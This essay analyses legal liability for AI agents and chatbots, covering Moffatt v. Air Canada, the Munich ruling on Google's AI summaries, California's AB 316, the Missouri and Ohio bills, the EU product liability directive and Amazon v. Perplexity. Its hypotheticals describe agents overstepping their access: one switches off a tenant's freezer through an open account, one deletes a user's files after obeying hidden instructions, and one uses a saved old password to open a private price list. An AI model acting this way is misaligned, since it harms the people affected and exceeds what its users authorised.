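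Option C also lets the buyer speculate. The chain can keep all 10,000 jugs if the price rises to $25 the morning after the order, or reject them if it falls to $15. Only the prompt-notice requirement limits this. Option D looks better for ordinary trade because it makes the buyer check its orders and lets the seller treat silence as final.

The parties can also list the systems they will accept. In one version of the draft, a party that uses an unlisted system is still bound by what the system does, must compensate the other side for resulting losses, and may lose the right to plead that an outcome was unexpected. These terms affect only the parties that sign them.

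### Why attribution suits contracts better than injuries

Attributing software's act to a person or company comes closer to deciding liability in contract law than in accident law. If a court treats a driverless car's turn as its owner's, it usually still has to decide whether the turn was careless. A buyer, however careful, generally owes the price of what it ordered. If the law attributes a software agent's order for 10,000 jugs to a café chain, the seller does not have to prove that the software was defective or that it fell short of what a reasonable buyer would have done.

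The parties also chose to deal with each other, so they can agree on a spending limit, require human approval above it and adjust the price to reflect who bears the risk. The cyclist in the Texas example could not negotiate with the owner of the car that hit him.

Mistaken orders can also often be reversed, unlike a brain injury. A phone call before the jugs leave the warehouse may save most of the $200,000. The buyer can easily cap its agent's spending, and the seller can easily query a strange order. A rule that holds the buyer to the order unless the seller should have spotted the error encourages both precautions.

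These advantages shrink when an agent sends money that nobody can recover, or places a thousand orders before anyone checks them. They also shrink when one side writes all the terms, as companies usually do in consumer contracts.

### The airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim for a refund from the airline. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. The airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply afterwards for its reduced bereavement fare, but employees later explained that the airline did not allow this.

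Air Canada in effect suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The airline's argument would have left Moffatt with a claim against the chatbot, which had no money and could not be sued.

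The chatbot's answer also included a link to a page with the correct policy, according to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*. The tribunal still found the airline liable, holding that a customer need not check one part of a company's website against another, Business Law Today reports. This seems right, since a customer who has to verify every answer gains little from asking the chatbot.

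Moffatt won $650.88 in damages from Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). This is narrower than the rule lawyers often cite the case for, that companies must honour what their chatbots promise. Attributing the chatbot's words to Air Canada was not enough to make it liable. An airline that could show thorough testing might have defeated the negligence claim, although a customer might then argue that the chatbot had made a contractual promise. The decision came from a tribunal, not a court, so it does not bind other judges.

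### Google's summaries as Google's own words

Moffatt had chosen to use the airline's website, but two publishing companies in Munich had no dealings with the software that described them. In January 2026, people searched Google for the publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. They saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's software writes above its search results. It began with "Yes" and falsely linked the publishers to subscription traps run by unrelated firms.

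The publishers complained to Google by letter, email and online form on February 2. A search on February 10 still produced similar text. On May 28, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German courts normally treat a search engine as an indirect contributor to what other people publish. It has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it cannot investigate every page it lists and the internet would be unusable without search engines. Google wanted the same treatment for its summaries, but the court held that they were Google's own statements.

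The judges noted that the software had organised the material in its own words and added advice to readers. More importantly, it had made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The source it listed first did not mention the publishers. Google could have compared the summary with those pages without contacting their authors. People also do not need AI summaries to use a search engine.

The court also worried about a liability gap. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

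Google replied that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court compared people who read only the summary to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The summary also carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The tribunal in *Moffatt* had treated the link to the correct fare policy in much the same way.

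This attribution has limits. German law strongly protects opinions, and the court accepted that calling a firm "known for dubious business practices" was partly an opinion. But PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court gave this opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and nobody held it as a conviction. The court therefore treated the words as Google's own when deciding who must stop publishing them, but not fully as Google's when considering freedom of expression. This apparent inconsistency follows the approach in *Fowler* of taking a fiction no further than its purpose requires, since a company loses little freedom of expression when a court bans an opinion that nobody there held.

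The judges noted that an order to stop does not depend on fault (LG München I, 2026, in German). A claim for damages normally does, so the publishers might still have to show that Google had been careless. Their repeated complaints would help them do so.

The Munich court relied on the fact that Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so Google would gain nothing by choosing not to look at the summaries. The English test for who publishes an AI's words, by contrast, discourages a company from checking what its AI writes. The Munich court's reasoning is harder to apply to Scott Shambaugh's case, because the operator of MJ Rathbun offered the agent to the public but did not control the models it ran on.

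Other German courts have been more cautious. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI summary could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the summary at issue was not false. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes a Berlin ruling from June 1, four days after the Munich decision. A perfume maker complained that Google's AI answers used its trademarks while directing people to cheaper imitations. The Berlin court found that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising, because users would understand the answers as search results and each statement had a supporting link.

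The two rulings are compatible because they concerned different laws and the Berlin summaries stayed close to their sources. They suggest that a provider can reduce its risk by keeping summaries faithful to the pages they cite. The Munich order is only interim, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

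## California's ban on the defence that the AI acted alone

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section covers lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and it bars the defendant from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Legislators justified the ban by citing Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own words, even though a small Canadian tribunal had rejected it.

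The ban only takes away one argument, that the AI acted alone, from whichever defendant the victim has managed to find and sue. It is not a deeming rule, because it doesn't designate who must pay or treat a fictional event as real. It applies to a very wide range of software, from search engines and social media algorithms to the most advanced models, according to an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025).

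### Why legislators thought it necessary

Nobody had won a case with this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) mentions only one attempt, Air Canada's. The California Assembly's *AB 316* (2025), the final analysis before the last vote, calls the bill "largely preemptive" and notes that companies facing claims over AI had relied on other arguments, such as free speech.

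The groups that proposed the bill did not want to wait for a test case. One of them, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, complained that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability law as a corner shop. In a published letter, it compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. It also pointed out that AI has no liability insurance or bank account, so a victim can collect nothing for any fault assigned to the software.

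Unions, consumer groups and the state's association of plaintiffs' lawyers supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Chamber of Progress objected that the bill barred a defence before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet feared that it would create strict liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a narrower and better objection, that a court might exclude all evidence about how the AI behaved, even if it helped to show what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it or who else was at fault.

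Legislators amended the bill twice. The original version, which Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced in January 2025, covered defendants who "developed or used" AI, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). By the end of April it also covered those who "modified" AI, which includes companies that adapt someone else's model. On September 2 the Senate added a clause that addresses the narrower objection in almost the same words. Under it, a defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or entity was at fault.

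The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) still listed TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents after that change. But the Senate passed the bill 38–0, the Assembly agreed 78–0, and the governor signed it on October 13, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

### A spoiled freezer

Suppose a property manager in California uses an AI agent to reduce a building's electricity bill. The agent switches off the freezer of a restaurant on the ground floor, and $40,000 worth of food spoils. The manager had tested the agent for three months, given it access only to the lights and heating in shared areas, and checked its logs every day. The agent reached the freezer through an account that an outside electrician had carelessly left open.

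If the restaurant sues the manager for negligence, it still has to prove duty, breach and causation. Duty is fairly easy to establish, because a manager should take care not to damage tenants' property. Breach is much harder, because the restaurant has to identify something a reasonable manager would have done that this one did not, and section 1714.46 does not help with that. The manager can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do with the electrician's account, and that the electrician was at fault.

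The manager would probably win without needing the banned defence. The restaurant could still sue the electrician, or the agent's developer if it could prove carelessness or a defect. If those claims failed, it would bear the loss itself. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill did not make it easier for plaintiffs to prove their case, although the group wanted California to go further.

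Now suppose the manager skipped the tests and gave the agent the building's master password. The restaurant can easily prove a breach. Section 1714.46 bars the manager from arguing that the agent switched off the freezer on its own, so the manager's carelessness did not cause the loss.

### A restatement of the law, or a real limit

How much the ban hurts the manager depends on whether the defence that the AI acted alone would have worked before 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this "theoretical defense" would probably have failed. It saw the bill as only writing down the "obvious" principle that people are responsible for the harm their tools do, whether or not the tools act autonomously. On this reading, the statute restates existing law and saves plaintiffs the expense of arguing the point.

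On the other reading, the section limits what defendants can argue about intervening causes. If an independent event comes between someone's carelessness and the harm, a court may decide that the careless person did not legally cause the harm. Courts are generally more likely to do so if the event was another person's deliberate and unforeseeable act. An agent that makes its own plan and finds its own way to the freezer is more like such a person than a faulty switch is, so without the section a defendant might have persuaded a court to treat it as one.

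The California Assembly analysis supports this second reading. It claims that courts weigh the independent-cause argument case by case, and that the bill would remove that argument. In its hypothetical example, a company skips safety tests on navigation software for driverless cars. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and severely injures a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian would win by showing flaws in the design or testing, whatever the software "decided" to do. The Senate Appropriations Committee also warned that the bill might improve plaintiffs' chances and encourage new lawsuits, which would cost the state about $10,500 for each day in court.

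The September amendment weakens this reading. According to the California Assembly analysis, the bill seeks to stop defendants arguing that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had quoted the same passage in May. A court should give the passage little weight because it was out of date when the Assembly cast its last vote.

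A court could reconcile the two readings by asking whether the defendant could make the same argument about an ordinary machine. If a faulty timer had cut the power to the freezer, the manager could argue that the failure was too freakish for anyone to foresee, and it should be able to argue the same about an agent. But it could not escape blame by saying that the timer had made its own decision. Under this approach, the section stops courts from treating software as if it were an independent human wrongdoer. Courts would probably have refused to do that anyway, in which case the section changes little, but it removes a temptation that will grow as agents become more capable.

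The section probably also stops a jury from assigning part of the blame to the software. A defendant may point to the fault of another "person or entity", and an AI agent is presumably neither. If a jury could assign fault to the agent, it could find the agent 60% at fault, and the restaurant would recover only $16,000 of its $40,000.

No published decision appears to have applied the section yet. Lawyers who have written about it mostly describe it as modest. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and Baker McKenzie expects that the ordinary law on defects, component parts and failure to warn will remain important in cases about agents.

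### Missouri's attempt to name someone

Other bills would specify who is responsible, some by treating a deployer as the product's maker and others by attributing a human state of mind to what an AI does. A larger group starts by declaring that AI is not a person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, counts twelve states where legislators have introduced them since 2022 and four that have enacted one: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Many of the bills share nearly identical wording.

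Declaring that AI is not a person is not enough for a victim, who also needs a rule that makes somebody pay. Sponsors of such declarations often present them as rules about liability. Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* quotes the bill's sponsor, Maynard, as saying that if AI is not a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". But software is not a legal person in Texas either, and the cyclist hit by a driverless car there may still have nobody to sue.

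The committee-approved version of Missouri's AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act, the Missouri House's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769*, would have declared AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under state law". That works much like a deeming rule, because it would have bound courts even if an AI turned out to be conscious. The bill would also have made "the deployer or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the AI caused, directly or indirectly, whether people used the system as intended or misused it.

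The property manager deployed the agent, so on a literal reading of the bill it would owe the restaurant $40,000 however careful it had been. Other parts of the bill make that less certain. One says that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would hardly matter if deployers were liable without negligence. Another protects a deployer from liability for a user's misuse alone unless someone proves negligence or a design defect.

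The phrase "deployer or user" also leaves open which of them is liable when they are different parties. Suppose a man follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and falls ill. The company that runs the chatbot could argue that he was the user who "employed" it, which would make him responsible for his own injury. The bill does not rule out this reading, though legislators surely did not intend it and a court would probably resist it.

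Developers would be liable if a defect in the system's design, construction or instructions caused the harm, much as they are under product liability law. Someone who gives an AI system away under an approved open-source licence is not a developer under the bill. The bill also provides that a developer's wrongdoing does not make "the developer" liable, which is apparently a drafting error. The drafters presumably meant the deployer, but the official summary, the Missouri House's *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, contains the same mistake.

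The Missouri bill would give developers and deployers a reason to supervise their systems by exempting those who followed a recognised risk-management standard from punitive damages and criminal liability for negligence. They would still have to compensate the victim. Missouri could write its own standard, based on one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and the federal standard would apply if the state had none.

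The original bill, the Missouri House's *House Bill No. 1746*, was tougher on parent companies. A company's owners do not normally answer for its debts, but a court can sometimes make them pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The bill let courts do this after significant harm on any of three grounds:

- Somebody had deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money in order to avoid paying damages.
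- The corporate structure had served to hide or deflect liability.
- The parent had directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind other companies.

The committee's version dropped this clause, leaving victims with whatever the ordinary law on parent companies allows.

### How the Missouri bills failed

The bill met little resistance at first. Nobody spoke against it at the House hearing, and the Emerging Issues Committee approved it 10–0. It received another favourable report on March 30, 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

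In Missouri, Senator Joe Nicola put similar provisions into Senate Bill 1012. He told a hearing that the state would not let anyone say "It's the machine's fault", according to Government Technology. The bill stalled in April because senators feared the Trump administration would retaliate by withholding nearly $900 million for rural broadband, as Route Fifty's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026) reports.

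The Senate passed the bill on May 6. Six days later the House Emerging Issues Committee, which had unanimously approved the House version, held a hearing and voted the Senate bill down, according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. In *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, testimony given that day for the technology trade group NetChoice, Bos (2026) said the bill would create an "untenable regulatory and liability regime". But the bill also regulated political advertising and the use of AI in health care, according to the Jefferson County Leader, so members may not have turned against the liability rule.

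### Ohio's similar bill

Ohio Representative Thad Claggett's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, copies much of Missouri's original wording. It makes the "owner or user" of an AI system responsible for harm and defines an owner to include anyone who creates, deploys or operates the system. According to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), Claggett wants courts to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

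Missouri's original bill would have let courts pierce the veil to reach a parent company on three grounds. Ohio's bill uses the same grounds but protects the parent from veil-piercing for violations of the bill unless the victim proves one of them. Missouri's bill would also void any attempt to shift blame "solely" onto the AI, whereas Ohio's would void any attempt to hold the AI itself liable. Ohio's clause might not stop a defendant from arguing "the agent did it, so I was not at fault", because that defendant is not asking a court to hold the agent liable.

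The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed Ohio's bill as still pending in June.

| | California | Missouri House substitute | Ohio House Bill 469 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the harm | Not specified | Deployer or user | Owner or user |
| Developers | Cannot plead that the AI acted autonomously | Liable for defects | Liable for defects |
| Parent companies | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Protected unless the victim proves one of three grounds |
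| Outcome | In force | Failed in 2026 | Pending in June 2026 |

### What each approach gives the restaurant

If a court read Missouri's rule literally, the restaurant would recover from the careful manager without proving negligence, whereas in California it would probably lose that case. Under the Missouri rule, the restaurant would also know where to start, which matters when several companies were involved with the agent and $40,000 would not pay for a long investigation of what each did.

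California's rule applies equally to the manager, the agent's developer and any firm that modified the agent, so the restaurant can sue all three, and none of them can use the agent's autonomy as a defence. Missouri's bill voids only attempts to put the blame "solely" on the AI, so a defendant might accept a small share of the blame and try to leave the rest with the agent. California's rule also avoids choosing the wrong party in advance. If the developer had caused the loss by releasing an update it knew to be dangerous, Missouri's bill would still designate the manager, and the restaurant would need to prove a defect to hold the developer liable.

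A legislature could enact both rules, since Missouri's designates a responsible party and California's removes a defence. But neither requires anyone to carry insurance. If the manager were a company with $5,000 in the bank, the restaurant could win a clear victory under Missouri's rule and still be $35,000 short, unless it could recover the rest from an insurer, a parent company or someone else who was liable.

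## Product laws that treat a stand-in as the maker

Someone injured by a defective product normally sues its maker, but this is of little use if the maker is abroad, unknown or bankrupt. Some product laws therefore name a stand-in, usually a nearer firm that imported, sold or altered the product. The EU's 1985 product liability directive used an explicit legal fiction, deeming importers to be producers and treating a shop as the producer if the shop could not say who had made or supplied the goods.

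Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), mostly makes the stand-ins liable without treating them as the manufacturer. But it still treats a firm as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on somebody else's product or substantially alters it, and many companies that sell AI agents do one or both.

### The EU's chain of defendants

The new directive keeps liability for defective products strict and settles an old dispute by listing software as a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, writes that software here includes cloud services as well as programs installed on a computer.

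Article 8 lists whom the victim can sue, starting with the manufacturer. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the authorised representative, a person in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to handle specified tasks. If there is neither, liability falls on the fulfilment service provider, a firm that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product without owning it. Such a firm can hardly check the code inside a boxed robot, so liability is misplaced unless the firm can recover the money from the manufacturer.

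A distributor, such as a shop, is liable only if the victim can't identify anyone in the EU from the groups above and the distributor doesn't name such a party, or its own supplier, within one month of being asked. This gives shops a good reason to keep records. The same rule applies to an online marketplace if an ordinary consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader it controls, was selling the product. Denmark's draft law goes further by making distributors liable unless they can show they were not at fault, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

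Article 8 also treats a firm as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market or into service. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
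- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

EUbusiness says the chain ensures that a victim can always claim from somebody within the EU, which is roughly true for physical goods because somebody has to ship them. But a developer in California can sell an agent from its own website to a customer in Lisbon without an importer, a warehouse or a shop. Unless the developer has appointed a representative in the EU, the customer may have nobody there to sue.

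The chain does little about bankruptcy either. If a German manufacturer fails, there is no importer to hold liable, and a shop escapes liability by naming the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer has no money. The directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to.

### What the victim still has to prove

The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than the law requires. When deciding this, the court considers how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, which matters for an agent that changes with use.

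A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, such as an agent's logs. The directive then eases the proof through presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
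- It presumes either or both if the victim faces excessive technical difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these, but an importer cannot escape by proving that it had nothing to do with the design.

These rules would help the cyclist hit by the driverless car in the Texas example, since a court might well call that turn an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer could still raise the development risk defence, which argues that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries can drop this defence, as Finland's draft does. Manufacturers also normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or missing safety updates while the product was still within their control.

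A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

### Which countries are ready

The directive covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products sold before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on December 9. The EU corrected the date in May.

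A directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, and governments have until December 9 to pass it. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and another twelve with drafts, including Germany. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky, which brings the total to at least four of the 27 member states. Austria had only a ministry's draft by December 4, and Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

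In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely directly on the directive in a claim against a company. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a consumer in Madrid may still find it harder to win a claim over the same agent than one in Munich.

### A small firm and a foreign model

Suppose that in 2027 a 15-person firm in Leipzig downloads a new AI model developed by a large company outside the EU. The model is open-weight, meaning that the developer lets anyone copy and alter its trained parameters. The firm trains the model further, connects it to a computer's file system and sells the result under its own name as an agent that tidies home computers. Marta, a freelance translator, asks the agent to remove duplicate files. The agent deletes 20 years of family photographs and her clients' documents, installs faulty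 firmware that ruins two devices, and cancels her holiday.

| Marta's loss | Cost | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering the photographs | €1,800 | Yes |
| A laptop she uses for work and at home | €1,000 | Yes |
| Recovering her clients' documents | €900 | No, she uses this data professionally |
| A backup drive she uses only for work | €200 | No, business property |
| The non-refundable holiday | €600 | No, a purely financial loss |

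She can therefore claim €2,800 of her €4,500. The old directive would have deducted €500 from a claim for property damage, but the new one has no such threshold. Compensation for distress depends on national law, and German law probably gives her nothing for distress over lost photographs. She could try to recover the other €1,700 under her contract with the firm. The contract's terms may limit that claim, but they cannot limit her claim under the directive.

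These exclusions matter for AI agents because many of them handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. An agent that emptied Marta's savings through bad trades would cost her more than the Leipzig one did, but the directive would give her no compensation. The directive also wouldn't cover damage to Scott Shambaugh's reputation, although it does cover medically recognised psychological harm.

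The firm is the natural defendant. Deleting family photographs when asked to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect. If the firm blames the foreign model, Marta can answer that a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it builds into its product, so she does not need to find out which company caused the error.

The Leipzig firm is the manufacturer because it developed the agent and sold it under its own name, so arguing that it only modified the developer's product would not help it. A modifier is not liable if the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. That defence could work for a firm that only added a menu, but further training changes parameters throughout a model, so an unaffected part is hard to identify. It is also unclear whether adapting an open-weight model counts as a substantial modification.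 The developer may have foreseen that people would build agents with the model, and by licensing everyone to alter it, the developer may have consented to the change, which the directive would then treat as within the developer's control.

Marta could also sue the developer, as the maker of a defective component, and claim the full €2,800 from either company. The developer might rely on the exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that published a model purely for research would have a good chance of qualifying. A company that gives away a model to promote its paid services would have a weaker case, because under the directive supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge. Januschewsky, who writes for small software businesses, also thinks the commercial setting matters more than whether the software is free, though he is not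 certain.

After paying Marta, the firm can seek recourse from the developer under national law, but only if the developer was itself liable to her. The licence may disclaim all liability. The directive stops such a disclaimer from binding Marta, but it may still bind the firm. If the developer were a small business and the firm had waived recourse by contract, the directive would bar the firm's claim. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's draft left this rule out as unnecessary because contract law already lets the parties agree to such a waiver. To recover the money, the firm would have to prove that the model itself was defective and perhaps enforce a judgment abroad, which makes no sense for €2,800.

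So the firm will probably bear the loss. That may be fair even if the error began in the developer's model, because the firm could have kept deleted files for 30 days at little cost. The firm would still owe Marta the whole €2,800 if a stranger's hidden instructions had caused the deletion and the agent was defective for obeying them. But if the agent caused the same loss to each of 5,000 customers, the firm would owe €14 million and go bankrupt, and the customers would have to pursue the foreign developer.

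### American bills that put the deployer in the developer's place

The AI LEAD Act (US Senate, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, 2025) deals more directly with a missing or bankrupt developer. The bill, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would make a developer liable for careless design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, and for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the developer had taken all possible care.

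The bill deems a deployer "liable as a developer" if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and so caused the harm. A court may also hold even a blameless deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is not a party to the case because it is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must release a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system.

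A deployer that pays as a stand-in can claim the money back from the developer, along with its legal costs, but will recover little if the developer is bankrupt. The rule still gives businesses a reason to buy AI from solvent suppliers they can sue, or to insist on insurance. It is harsh on a small shop that used a popular chatbot as intended, but without it the victim would bear the loss.

The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive court papers before making a system available there. The US attorney general would keep a public register of these agents and could seek a court order against developers that failed to appoint one. Such an order cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Unlike the EU's authorised representative, the agent would not have to pay for harm caused by the system.

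Two state bills copy much of this approach but leave out the rule on missing and bankrupt developers: Maryland House Bill 712, *Civil Actions* (2026), and Vermont's H.792, *Liability standards for developers and deployers of artificial intelligence systems* (2026).

| Bill | What the deployer must have done | If the developer is bankrupt or out of reach | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use | The deployer can be liable in its place | September 2025, sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
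| Maryland House Bill 712 | Made a material and substantial change, or intentionally misused the system contrary to an express warranty | No special rule | February 2026, sent to the House Judiciary Committee |
| Vermont H.792 | The same as in Maryland | No special rule | 2026 |

The rule on modification adds less than it seems to, because all three bills already define a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a system. That definition matters most for small firms, because Maryland and Vermont exclude individuals and small businesses from the definition of a deployer but not from that of a developer. The Leipzig firm would probably count as a developer in either state. The exclusion is also oddly broad. It covers a business with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users, so a hospital group with 5,000 employees and 9,000 users would qualify.

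The state bills cover more kinds of harm than the EU directive, including financial and reputational injury, so Marta could claim for her holiday. But she would have to prove that the developer had been careless and that a practical alternative design existed. Both bills also presume that a product is not defective if the developer followed industry practice on testing and disclosed the risks, or if the deployer followed a suitable risk-management policy, whereas the EU's presumptions favour the victim. However, Maryland's bill, like California's Assembly Bill 316, stops defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously.

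Vermont's bill would also reduce a deployer's liability by the share of the harm that the deployer can trace to another party's violation. Suppose a hospital modifies a diagnostic system and a patient suffers $100,000 of harm, 70% of which the hospital can trace to a violation by a developer that has since gone bankrupt. The patient would collect $30,000 from the hospital. Under the EU directive, if the hospital counted as a manufacturer, it would owe the patient the full $100,000 and would itself have to pursue the bankrupt developer.

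## Crimes and wrongs that require intent

A firm can be liable for a defective product without knowing about the defect, but many laws depend on what somebody knew or wanted. Someone who spends money from another person's account is a thief only if they know the money isn't theirs. If an AI agent pays a bill from the wrong account, a rule that attributes the payment to the agent's user establishes that the user spent the money, but not that they knew whose it was. Criminal lawyers call the required state of mind *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Some civil wrongs, such as fraud, also require a particular state of mind.

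### Who entered Amazon's computers

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon sued because the Assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, which Amazon said broke its terms of service. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization. Amazon also had to show that Perplexity obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

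On March 9, 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The court thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, even though the customers had. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the injunction.

The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers. From this, the appeals court concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not have accessed them itself, because the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).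 Amazon's claim under California's anti-hacking law was likely to fail for the same reason.

The Act is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve serious doubts about the meaning of such statutes in the defendant's favour. According to the law firm Shumaker, the judges worried that Amazon's reading might let prosecutors accuse ordinary users of conspiracy, or of aiding a crime, merely for using an AI assistant on a website.

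The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in these two laws, on the facts before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions, and it said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges decided only who was likely to win. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

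The result could change if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly, as they do with many agents that run on a company's own servers. The route the data takes is a sensible way to decide who entered a computer, but it is little evidence of who knew what the agent would do there.

### When the user did not know

Perplexity's users had told the Assistant to go to Amazon. Suppose instead that a photographer asks an agent on her laptop to find the lowest price for a lens. The agent finds a former employer's password saved in her browser and uses it to open a wholesaler's private price list.

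Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the photographer probably accessed the wholesaler's computer, because the agent was her tool. But the Act requires intentional access, and she had only asked for a price. If the developer's servers never contacted the wholesaler's, the developer did not access the computer, and the agent cannot break the Act because it is not a person. In that case nobody has broken the Act, although the photographer might have if she had typed in the old password herself. This seems acceptable, since the Act is aimed at people who break in on purpose and nobody here did.

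Her legal position changes with what she knows. If she sees the price list open and tells the agent to carry on, she is intentionally using the list from then on. If the agent did the same thing last week and she then asked it to stop telling her how it finds prices, a court might find wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of confirming something one strongly suspects. American courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but not ordinary carelessness.

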